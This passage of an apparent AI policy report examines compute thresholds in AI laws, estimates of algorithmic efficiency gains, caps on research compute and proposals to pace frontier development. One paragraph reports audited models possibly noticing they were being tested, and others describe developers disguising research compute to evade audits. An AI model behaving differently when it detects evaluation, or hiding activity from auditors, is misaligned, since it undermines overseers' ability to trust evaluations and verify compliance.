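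Legislators have faced the same problem with information. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would at first have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions online. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the version Congress passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions, so chemistry teachers and publishers of mining manuals were unaffected. They think that restricting what AI companies may release puts the burden on toolmakers instead of the people who do the harm, and that governments should need strong reasons for such restrictions.

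This approach works well for hosted models. Hacking is a crime whatever tool the hacker uses, a company can check its users as pharmacists check prescriptions, and a hospital could allow a virology module only on machines inside its own laboratory. The approach works badly for downloaded models, because traffic police can stop a car and ask for a licence, but nobody can see who is running a model at home. That leaves only rules on use, which mostly take effect after the harm is done.

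Punishment afterwards is enough for most crimes but clearly not for causing an epidemic. For the worst harms, governments have tended to control materials as well as conduct. In the United States, laboratories that keep the most dangerous pathogens must register, and their staff must pass a security check. These rules apply to anyone who handles the pathogens, whether their instructions came from a textbook, a colleague or a model.

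## Algorithmic efficiency gains and the rules based on training compute

Rules on dangerous pathogens work partly because laboratories can count their vials. Training compute is the closest thing AI has to a countable material, and legislators have based laws on it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. A model above the threshold counts as a frontier model, and its developer takes on safety duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

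A compute threshold is attractive because a developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, and larger runs have usually produced more capable models. A government can therefore identify the models most likely to be dangerous before anyone has tested them, and spare small companies the paperwork. But the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, while the threshold in the statute stays the same.

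### The compute needed for a fixed ability

Suppose a developer improves its methods, and a run of 10^25 operations now produces a model as good as one that used to take 6 × 10^25. The compute-equivalent gain is six, because a developer using the old methods would need six times the compute to match the result. If the gain is g every year, the compute needed to reach a fixed ability after t years is

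C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is the compute it takes today. A developer can also spend the gain on a better model. If it keeps its training runs at the same size C, then after t years it gets a model that would take C × g^t operations with today's methods. Researchers call this larger number effective compute.

### Why estimates of the yearly gain run from 3 to 60

Companies publish little about how they train their models, so researchers mostly estimate g from outside. For each model they need a release date, an ability score and an estimate of training compute, which is often a guess.

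In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's ability equals k × ln(F) + b, where F is its training compute, k is how much ability rises with each unit of ln(F), and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated an average k of 0.168 by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, in each of three generations of LLaMA. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. To get one year's improvement in b from compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

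That sixfold figure depends on k. The second LLaMA generation gives a fourfold yearly gain and the third gives twentyfold, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues distrust the twentyfold result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

A simpler method is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with record-low compute, and fit a trend line to them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, used this method on models from 2023 to 2025. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports a median efficiency gain of 16-fold a year across levels of ability and a weighted average of about 60-fold. At 60-fold, the compute needed for a given level of ability halves about every two months. The paper forecasts a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to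 200-fold.

At the other end of the range, MIRI cites an earlier study covering 2012 to 2023 that found a gain of about threefold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that put the gain at threefold or fourfold, one of which is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

These numbers differ largely because they measure different things. The 60-fold figure is for catching up, or matching an ability that someone else has already shown. The first model to reach a level may use more compute than it needs, and later developers know that the level is reachable. They can also train on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the ability of the larger model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. That is a 33-fold gain if one leaves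 out the compute used to train the larger model. Ho and colleagues excluded such models because they wanted to relate ability to the compute of the final training run, and compute spent on the larger model could distort that relationship.

Researchers also disagree about what to count. The threefold estimate covers only pretraining. Developers have since put much more effort into later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which models practice on graded tasks, and there is little public data on how much compute this takes. Better data counts as an efficiency gain in most estimates, even when the training algorithm stays the same. Benchmarks also bias the estimates, because developers can tune models to do well on them.

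Epoch AI's own guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, but there is good reason to doubt it. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate would make the newer model's training about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't look different enough to account for that, so better data would have to explain much of the rest. In a more direct comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did far better than GPT-3 on a test of general knowledge after a similar amount of training compute, which implies a gain of two to five times a year.

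The training compute needed for a given ability likely falls several times over each year, though it is hard to give a more exact figure. The catch-up rate is the relevant rate for a rule meant to keep an ability out of many hands, while the frontier rate matters more for predicting whether the leading companies' next models will exceed the compute threshold.

### What each rate does to a threshold

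Suppose that training a model to have a given ability takes 10^26 operations today and costs $100 million. Hardware gets cheaper as well. Heim and Pilz report in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is growth of about 1.4 times a year. The last column below assumes a slightly more cautious 1.3 times a year.

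| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after two years | Time until the ability takes only 10^25 | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 25 months | $6.6 million |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months | $1.6 million |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 | 12 months | $590,000 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months | $16,000 |

A law with a threshold of 10^26 would stop covering new models with this ability almost immediately, whichever row is right. A threshold of 10^25 would cover them for between seven months and two years. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore delay the loss of coverage, but only briefly if the catch-up estimates are right.

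To keep covering the same ability, legislators would have to divide the threshold by g every year. If g is six, a threshold of 10^26 operations would fall to 2.8 × 10^24 after two years, and the law would apply to anyone with $1.6 million to spend on training, including universities and small start-ups. If legislators leave the threshold alone, the law covers few developers, but the models it doesn't cover become more capable each year. After two years at the same rate, a run just under 10^26 would produce a model that takes 3.6 × 10^27 operations to train with today's methods. Lowering the threshold suits a legislature worried about one particular ability, such as help with making a pathogen, while keeping it fixed suits one that mainly wants to watch the leading companies.

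Cheaper hardware doesn't change the number of operations needed to train a model, so it doesn't affect which models a compute threshold covers. It does let more developers afford a training run of any given size. Heim and Pilz give a small example of the combined effect of cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

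### Frontier models below the line

The table describes developers repeating what others have already done, but leading developers' models can also fall below the threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's record of progress in pretraining, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so they would not count as frontier models as the California and New York laws define them.

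According to a blog post by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that it had trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 with less compute than the 10^26 threshold, for some tens of millions of dollars. Anthropic expected later models to be much bigger.

Kaplan's claim goes somewhat further than outside estimates. In the data Ho and colleagues used, which ended before the 2026 models, frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods and data would have produced about 0.3 units a year with no extra compute, a little over half of that rise.

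机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10^26 operations, even with no limit on the speed of its research. Since June, Anthropic has been asking legislators to lower the threshold to 10^25, which would bring more of its own models and more of its smaller competitors' models under the rules.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, reinforcement learning and producing synthetic training data all use a lot of it. A company with fifty times the chips can test far more ideas, some of which reduce the compute needed for the final training run. A threshold on a single training run leaves out the compute used for research, so a law could count a company's total research compute instead. Small developers would probably stay below that threshold for longer.

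Legislators could also use a measure other than compute. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would agree on levels of loss and not go below each one until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thinks loss is a useful early warning but a poor limit, mainly because it doesn't measure what models learn after pretraining. OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss than GPT-4.5 (0.902 against 0.876) but scored much higher on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (149 against 137). A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the stronger model.

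Kaplan also objects that a developer could respond by making its loss look worse, at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for loss. Or it could train a smaller model and rely on much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan suspects is less safe. In Anthropic's audits of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, though Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary because the largest was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested.

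Kaplan would combine loss with benchmark scores after training, targeted safety tests, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures track ability much better than compute does, but most require a finished model. A regulator that relied on them would lose the main advantage of a compute threshold, which is that it applies before training begins.

California may come to rely less on a compute threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out recommendations that the state write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. Dropping the threshold altogether would solve the problem of efficiency gains weakening it, but would also impose duties on small developers that SB 53 was designed to spare them.

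### Whether smaller developers catch up

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) distinguishes two effects of falling compute requirements. Through the access effect, more developers can afford to reach a given ability over time. Through the performance effect, each developer gets further on the same budget, so the best-funded still tend to reach new abilities first.

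Suppose a leader spends $100 million on each training run and a follower spends $1 million. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year and hardware improves 1.3-fold, each dollar buys 7.8 times as much effective compute as it did the year before. The follower matches the leader's present ability after about 27 months. By then the leader, still spending $100 million per run, has a hundred times the effective compute it started with. The follower needs 41 months if efficiency improves threefold a year, and 13 months if it improves sixtyfold.

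Heim and Pilz call this delay the critical period. It gives the leading companies time to warn governments about a dangerous ability and build defences with their stronger models. They think governments should prepare earlier for abilities that favour the attacker, if necessary by controlling access to compute. They also point out that some dangerous models, such as specialised ones for viral proteins, may need little compute to train, so a threshold of 10^26 or 10^25 would probably miss them from the start.

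The calculation assumes that budgets stay constant and that leaders and followers benefit equally from new methods. In practice, leaders have increased their spending faster than others, which lengthens the delay. Some methods also work better at large scale. In an experiment described by Epoch AI, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in training runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a technique provides a 1.1-fold gain at 10^20 operations and a fourfold gain at 10^25. A follower with a small budget would then gain much less from it than the leader did.

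Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson at MIT have argued that low-budget developers will, in a sense, catch up anyway. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI: Why "Meek," Low-Budget Models Could Soon Match High-Budget Performance* (2026) summarises their working paper. They compare a "meek" developer, who always spends $1,000 on training, with one who also starts at $1,000 but increases spending 3.6-fold each year. Both benefit from better methods, which double effective compute every eight months, and from better chips, which double it every two years.

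The argument rests on diminishing returns. The part of a model's loss that training can remove shrinks as a small power of effective compute, and Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that halving it takes roughly 90 times the compute. With these figures, the gap between the two developers widens for a little over three years, until it equals 24% of the loss they started with. It then shrinks to 10% after ten years and about 1% after twenty. In the tenth year, the frontier developer spends $366 million and the other spends $1,000.

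Fogelson and colleagues examine how a small gap in loss can still be a large gap in usefulness. They call a metric meek if the gap between the two developers on it eventually shrinks to zero, and mighty otherwise. Any metric with an upper limit is meek, because both developers end up close to the limit. A metric with no limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, assuming its growth is reasonably regular. If ability grows with the logarithm of compute, for instance, a developer whose compute multiplies faster each year pulls further ahead each year.

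The same skill can fall into either class depending on how one measures it. On the assumptions above, if the meek model fails one task in a hundred after ten years, the frontier model fails one in about 720. Their scores on a test marked out of 100 are nearly equal, at 99 and 99.9, but the frontier model is far better at completing hundreds of steps in a row without a mistake. Fogelson and colleagues expect abilities in the first class to spread widely and those in the second to stay with a few rich developers.

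This distinction helps determine what a compute threshold can protect against. If a harm needs only a fixed level of skill, developers below any fixed threshold will eventually be able to cause it, and the rule only delays this. In contests such as hacking, the best-funded developers matter longest, so a rule aimed at them stays useful. However, the mathematics describes the very long run and gives no date. In the example, the meek developer is still clearly behind after ten years, and a government dealing with a dangerous model in 2027 will care more about the next 27 months.

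### Training across scattered clusters

A threshold also depends on someone being able to detect a large run. At an assumed 10^15 operations per second per chip, 10^26 operations take about 12,900 chips running for 90 days. Developers normally put that many chips in one place because the chips have to exchange results constantly during training. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their changes over ordinary long-distance connections. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run this way.

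A training run split across several sites still uses the same total number of operations, so splitting it doesn't get around the law. But it does make cheating harder to detect, which is why Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips as well as looking for data centres. They think a state trying to hide a forbidden run would probably spread it out, so inspectors might have to monitor quite small sites.

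Rising efficiency makes this worse. After Kaplan's article appeared, the pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026) wrote in *backslashN's Shortform* that it was very bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. One proposal, known as Plan A, would let developers publish their methods because it assumes that monitors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models take less compute than the planners assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner.

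Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26 operations. If Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26, which is a guess, and newer methods have tripled efficiency since, matching it would still take 10^26. His correction is fair for now, but efficiency may improve sixfold a year. At that rate, matching the model with 90 days of training would take about 2,100 chips after one year and about 360 after two, which is five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

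## Whether policy can slow algorithmic progress

The estimate that 360 chips could match Claude Fable 5 in two years assumes that training methods keep improving sixfold a year whatever governments do. Governments can't undo improvements that developers have already published, such as the transformer. But this doesn't imply, as people often assume, that future improvements will arrive just as fast under any policy. Whether they will depends on what developers need in order to improve their methods.

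Typically, a researcher thinks of a change to the training recipe, writes the code, and compares a small model trained with the change to one trained without it. If the change helps, the team repeats the test on larger models, because some gains disappear with size and others appear only in larger models. Developers therefore need people with ideas, chips for experiments and, increasingly, AI systems that do part of the research. Anthropic tests each new model internally by having it speed up some training code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

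Governments can count chips more easily than ideas, so most proposals for slowing progress start with chips.

### How much compute past improvements took

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Some came from three earlier models on which those two built. For each improvement, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to estimate the total number of operations its experiments took and the speed of the hardware.

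Algorithmic improvements often take very little computation to develop. The experiments in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on no more than one machine with eight chips. Eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at full speed could do the same arithmetic in under an hour and a half. Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no operations, because they do the same calculation in a better way, and checking that the answer is the same doesn't require training a whole model. Some of these still need a lot of hardware to test. The experiments on ZeRO, a way of spreading one model's training over many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

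Barnett then asked how many of the 36 advances would still have been possible under a cap on compute. A government could cap the operations a group uses in a given period or the hardware it owns. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would have ruled out about half of the advances, and so would a cap of eight H100 chips. The two kinds of cap can differ a lot in strictness. Eight H100s running at full speed for 30 days perform about 2 × 10^22 operations, twenty times the monthly budget of 10^21 that Barnett gives as an example.

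Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Half the improvements would have been possible even if every laboratory had been limited to eight chips, and hardly any government would impose so strict a limit. Researchers would adapt too. They could run their chips for longer, abandon failing experiments sooner and look for ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett also doubts that American export controls do much to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which probably already have enough chips for this kind of research.

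The method's weaknesses mostly make caps look less effective than they would be. Papers describe the experiments that worked, so the estimates leave out the failures, which may have used far more compute. The estimates also leave out much of the later testing at larger scale. Closed companies keep their methods private and may need bigger experiments. On the other hand, the researchers had plenty of chips and little reason to economise, so they might have managed with less compute under a cap.

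Compute requirements are also rising. Among improvements that took a meaningful amount of compute, the total compute used grew about 2.5 times a year and the speed of the hardware about 2.1 times. If that continues to 2028, the typical improvement will take around 10^24 operations and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, though they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. Part of the trend probably reflects growing budgets, since researchers with more chips run bigger experiments. Barnett also warns against concluding that algorithmic progress is unmanageable, and suggests combining caps with other measures such as legal restrictions.

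### Improvements that only pay off at scale

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) sorts algorithmic improvements by how their value changes with compute, whereas a simple count treats them all as equally valuable. A compute-independent improvement helps about as much in a small training run as in a large one. A compute-dependent improvement helps a great deal in a large run but does little, or even harm, in a small one. The paper measures these benefits as compute-equivalent gains.

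An example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for its intermediate results. Its inventor tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, which had memory to spare. As Epoch AI explains, its benefits became clear only when developers built much larger models.

The biggest algorithmic improvements seem to be compute-dependent. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given result 20- to 50-fold. They estimate a gain of about sevenfold from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few parts of a large network for each token, with the greatest benefit in runs of more than 10^23 operations. When they trained small models, the compute-independent methods they tested gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent methods made the smallest models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew.

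The estimates come from different tasks and can't simply be multiplied together, but they suggest that a cap allowing half of Barnett's list might block much more than half of the value. Epoch AI raises a similar possibility, that much of the measured efficiency gain comes from scaling up a few changes that work better in larger runs. A cap on experiments might not stop people from inventing these changes, since the transformer's inventors needed only eight chips. But it would make it harder to learn which inventions matter, and a group limited to eight chips would gain little from knowing which ones do.

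Sanderson and colleagues nonetheless conclude that restrictions on hardware can't prevent all progress, and DeepSeek is their main evidence. They report that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for a comparable Llama model on better chips. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. Even if it is right, DeepSeek had thousands of chips at the time, so its success shows what a company can do with fewer chips than it wants, not with almost none. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

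### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

Both papers describe research that people did, but AI systems now do a growing share of such research. The best outside evidence of the effect comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

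*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The scores come from METR's main measure, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change.

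These figures are less certain than the headline suggests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the rest of the case because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster, which is a reasonable motive, but the 80% remains a judgement that readers have to take on trust.

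Doubling the pace of progress requires more than doubling researchers' output, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. In a note METR (2026) published in July, a researcher guessed that a 3.5-fold gain in researchers' output would double overall progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods, so she calculates that if the runs don't grow any faster, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings her figure to about ten.

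Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold productivity gain, but people are poor judges of their own productivity. Anthropic's engineers also contribute eight times as much code as they used to, but the company's *When AI builds itself* says this increase almost certainly overstates the real gain.

### Tadepalli's reply

METR ruled out training compute as the explanation, but training runs are only one use of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers can suddenly test far more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips to test them with. He uses a model that he credits to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

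progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes work done by people and by AI. If AI doubles labour and the company also doubles research compute, progress doubles. Doubling labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55, or 1.46, and doubling compute multiplies it by 2^0.45, or 1.37. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. If the two together account for the 80% that METR attributes to AI, AI's share falls to 44% and research compute's share is 36%. AI would then need to make researchers only twice as productive, a fifth of the multiplier Cotra's calculation requires.

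Tadepalli infers the growth in research compute from what a sensible company would do, and others disagree. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, says that labour has accelerated but compute growth has not. He takes this as evidence against economists who expect a shortage of compute to cancel out most of the benefit of faster researchers. If Tadepalli is right, the researchers also had more compute, so Davidson's evidence no longer counts against those economists. Public figures don't settle the matter. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, but this includes the chips that serve customers.

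The disagreement affects whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold in its safety policy. Cotra explains that the policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as models improving at twice the fastest rate the company sustained before AI contributed much. The cause must plausibly be AI doing the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently" do so. If compute accounts for a large part of the acceleration, Anthropic could argue that it hasn't. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it divides its compute, how much research AI does, and how well people oversee AI agents. Regular figures of this kind, checked by outsiders, would show who is right.

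### What a cut in research compute would do

Tadepalli argues that his reading favours rules that restrict research compute, and his model gives a rough estimate of how much they would slow progress. In the model, halving research compute while labour stays the same multiplies the rate of progress by 0.5^0.45, or 0.73, a 27% slowdown. A 90% cut slows progress by 64.5%. To see what this means for a compute threshold, suppose efficiency now improves sixfold a year. At 73% of the speed, it would improve by a factor of 6^0.73, or 3.7, a year.

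| Cut in research compute | Speed if labour is unaffected | Yearly efficiency gain | Time until an ability takes a tenth of the compute | Speed if AI does all the labour on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6-fold | 15 months | 100% |
| 50% | 73% | 3.7-fold | 21 months | 50% |
| 77% | 52% | 2.5-fold | 30 months | 23% |
| 90% | 35% | 1.9-fold | 43 months | 10% |

The last column departs from Tadepalli's calculation. AIs that do research run on chips, so a cap on a company's research chips limits its AI labour as well as its experiments. If AI did all the work, halving the chips would halve both inputs and therefore progress. Companies are somewhere between the two cases and moving towards the last column, so caps should become more effective as AI takes over the research. That depends on the cap covering the chips that run the AI researchers. If those chips count as something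 else, such as ordinary office use, AI labour could grow enough to cancel out the cap. A 6.6-fold rise in labour would make up for a 90% cut in compute for experiments.

The model's exponents are guesses, but this doesn't matter much, because halving compute slows progress by 29% in Cotra's version, which makes labour and compute equally important. The shape of the formula matters more. It lets extra labour make up for any loss of compute short of a total one, so a laboratory with a thousandth of its former chips could keep up by hiring enough people, which is hard to believe. If neither input could replace the other, halving compute would halve progress even with human researchers. The model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which has no obvious effect on the comparison. It also leaves out the possibility that scarcity would push researchers towards experiments that need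 less compute, as Barnett expects, and this makes the cuts look more effective than they would be.

Freezing research compute would be easier than cutting it, but a freeze could come too late. In GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli simulated AI taking over research while compute and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. The result depended most on how fast efficiency improves, which researchers measure poorly.

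### Restricting the research itself

Compute caps don't stop algorithmic research that needs little compute, so some people want to limit the research directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would cap the size of training runs and ban some research. The ban would cover work that moves AI towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and work that would make the agreement harder to verify, such as research on distributed training.

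A research ban would be much harder to verify than a cap on training. An experiment like those behind the transformer would take less than an afternoon on eight modern chips and leave no trace outside the building, so inspectors would have to watch people instead of chips. They could keep in touch with researchers who have the necessary skills, interview them privately, protect and reward whistleblowers, and ask why a group of well-known specialists has stopped publishing and moved to a military institute. Intelligence agencies already do some of this, but these methods would not catch a careful team of five people.

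A team of five that hid its work would still have trouble finding out whether its ideas work at scale. The most important improvements often need large tests, and large tests need chips that inspectors can find. A research ban combined with chip monitoring would therefore probably fail to stop small improvements but hold back many of the large ones. It would also stop companies from openly hiring thousands of people to do the research, which is how most progress happens now.

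Scientists have occasionally restrained themselves. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers generally observed it until scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference the following year. But the halt was short, covered a few types of experiment, and did not threaten anyone with billions of dollars in losses. A ban on improving AI training would have to last for years against strong commercial and military interests. Governments would also need to define what the ban covers, and the same software can both reduce electricity use and make it possible to train stronger models.

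### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes this to mean controlling when developers in some jurisdiction build AI above a given level of ability. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes pacing from a pause, which stops development and then has to restart it, perhaps in worse circumstances. Pacing means choosing a speed and changing it as society becomes better or worse prepared. Leicht complains that nobody has settled what this would involve in practice, so supporters claim benefits it might not bring and opponents attack things nobody has proposed.

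By December there were several specific suggestions, including Pachocki's idea of agreed levels of pretraining loss. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a legal "speed limit" on AI systems building their successors, as Parekh (2026) describes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Anthropic already uses a 14-day version internally.

A simple speed limit would make a company wait a fixed time before using a new model to build the next. If a company needs 60 days to produce each model, a 14-day wait stretches the cycle to 74 days and slows it by about a fifth. If AI later shortens the 60 days to 14, the same wait halves the speed. A fixed wait therefore slows companies only a little now and slows them most when AI research is fastest. Companies could weaken the rule by making fewer, larger jumps between models, so it would also need to measure how much better each model is, which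 raises the same problems as measuring ability.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that a company spends on making models more capable. Companies would log what their chips do, independent auditors would check the logs, and the public would see the totals. In the paper's example, a company begins with 64% of its compute on this kind of research and 19% on serving customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration by about a year. The 77% cut in the table above is this company's drop from 64% to 15%. In the model, that cut slows progress to roughly half speed, or a quarter if AI does all the labour. They don't think a year is enough to make AI safe, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's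 agreement.

### Cheating and rival states

A company under such a cap would be tempted to disguise its research, for example by recording an experiment as customer traffic or calling a new training method safety work. On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) admit that ordinary company logs wouldn't be enough to detect this, but argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even when companies try hard to cheat. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company reporting 15% might really be using 21%. In Tadepalli's model, this would make its progress about 16% faster than the rules allow. The cap would still be worth having with that much cheating, provided that rivals accept that no company's compliance can be verified exactly.

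The harder objection is that a country gains little by slowing down alone, as *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains. If the United States led China by six months and halved its speed while China kept its own pace, China would catch up in a year. Anthropic has taken the same position about companies, saying it would slow or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did so too.

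Lifland and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would also slow China, since Chinese companies learn from the answers of American models and would have weaker models and methods to copy or steal. This is probably right while China is behind, and it would extend the year somewhat. The effect would shrink as the gap closes, and Barnett's results suggest that Chinese laboratories have enough chips to make many improvements of their own. An American slowdown therefore seems useful for months, perhaps a year or two, but not permanently. A longer one would require the participation of China, and probably of every other country with thousands of advanced chips and the people to use them.

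### Antitrust law, concentrated power and lost benefits

American companies can't safely agree among themselves to slow down, because competitors who agree to limit what they develop risk breaking antitrust law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers accepted a settlement that barred such agreements. A good motive may not protect companies. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to let a society of engineers defend its ban on competitive bidding on the ground that competition would endanger the public. A court could reject a similar defense from companies that privately agreed on Pachocki's levels of loss. The antitrust risk mostly goes away if Congress imposes the limit, because companies would then be obeying a statute instead of an agreement with each other. This is a good reason to prefer a law, whether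 or not companies would keep their promises.

Limits might also entrench the companies already ahead. If every company could use only a certain share of its compute for research, a company with ten times as many chips as its rival could still do research with ten times as many. The auditors would see what every large laboratory is working on, and the officials who set the limits would have great power over the industry. Without limits, though, power may become concentrated faster, because the company whose AI is best at research would improve its models fastest, making its AI still better at research. A government could reduce entrenchment by letting smaller developers use a larger share of their compute for research, although this would also raise the total amount of research.

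Even if everybody complied, a slowdown would delay whatever benefits better models might bring, such as new drugs. Larsen and Dean's scheme recovers some of the loss by moving research chips to other uses. In the illustration of their plan, with research cut to about a fifth of compute, the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, so people would get about 2.7 times as much use out of existing models. That extra use would not help patients who need a drug that only next year's model could find, and nobody can say how many such patients there would be.

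Whether a slowdown is a plausible policy depends largely on how much of this loss voters would accept. In an October Associated Press-NORC poll quoted by josefely, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. The question included nothing about what they might have to give up.

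## Know-how: what is published, what is secret and what people carry

A country that slows its own AI research risks being overtaken, and how soon that happens depends partly on what other countries already know. Much of the knowledge is already public, as people who think governance is futile often say, but the rest is in company files, the habits of experienced researchers and the models themselves, and governments have different options for each.

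### Published, secret, tacit and built into models

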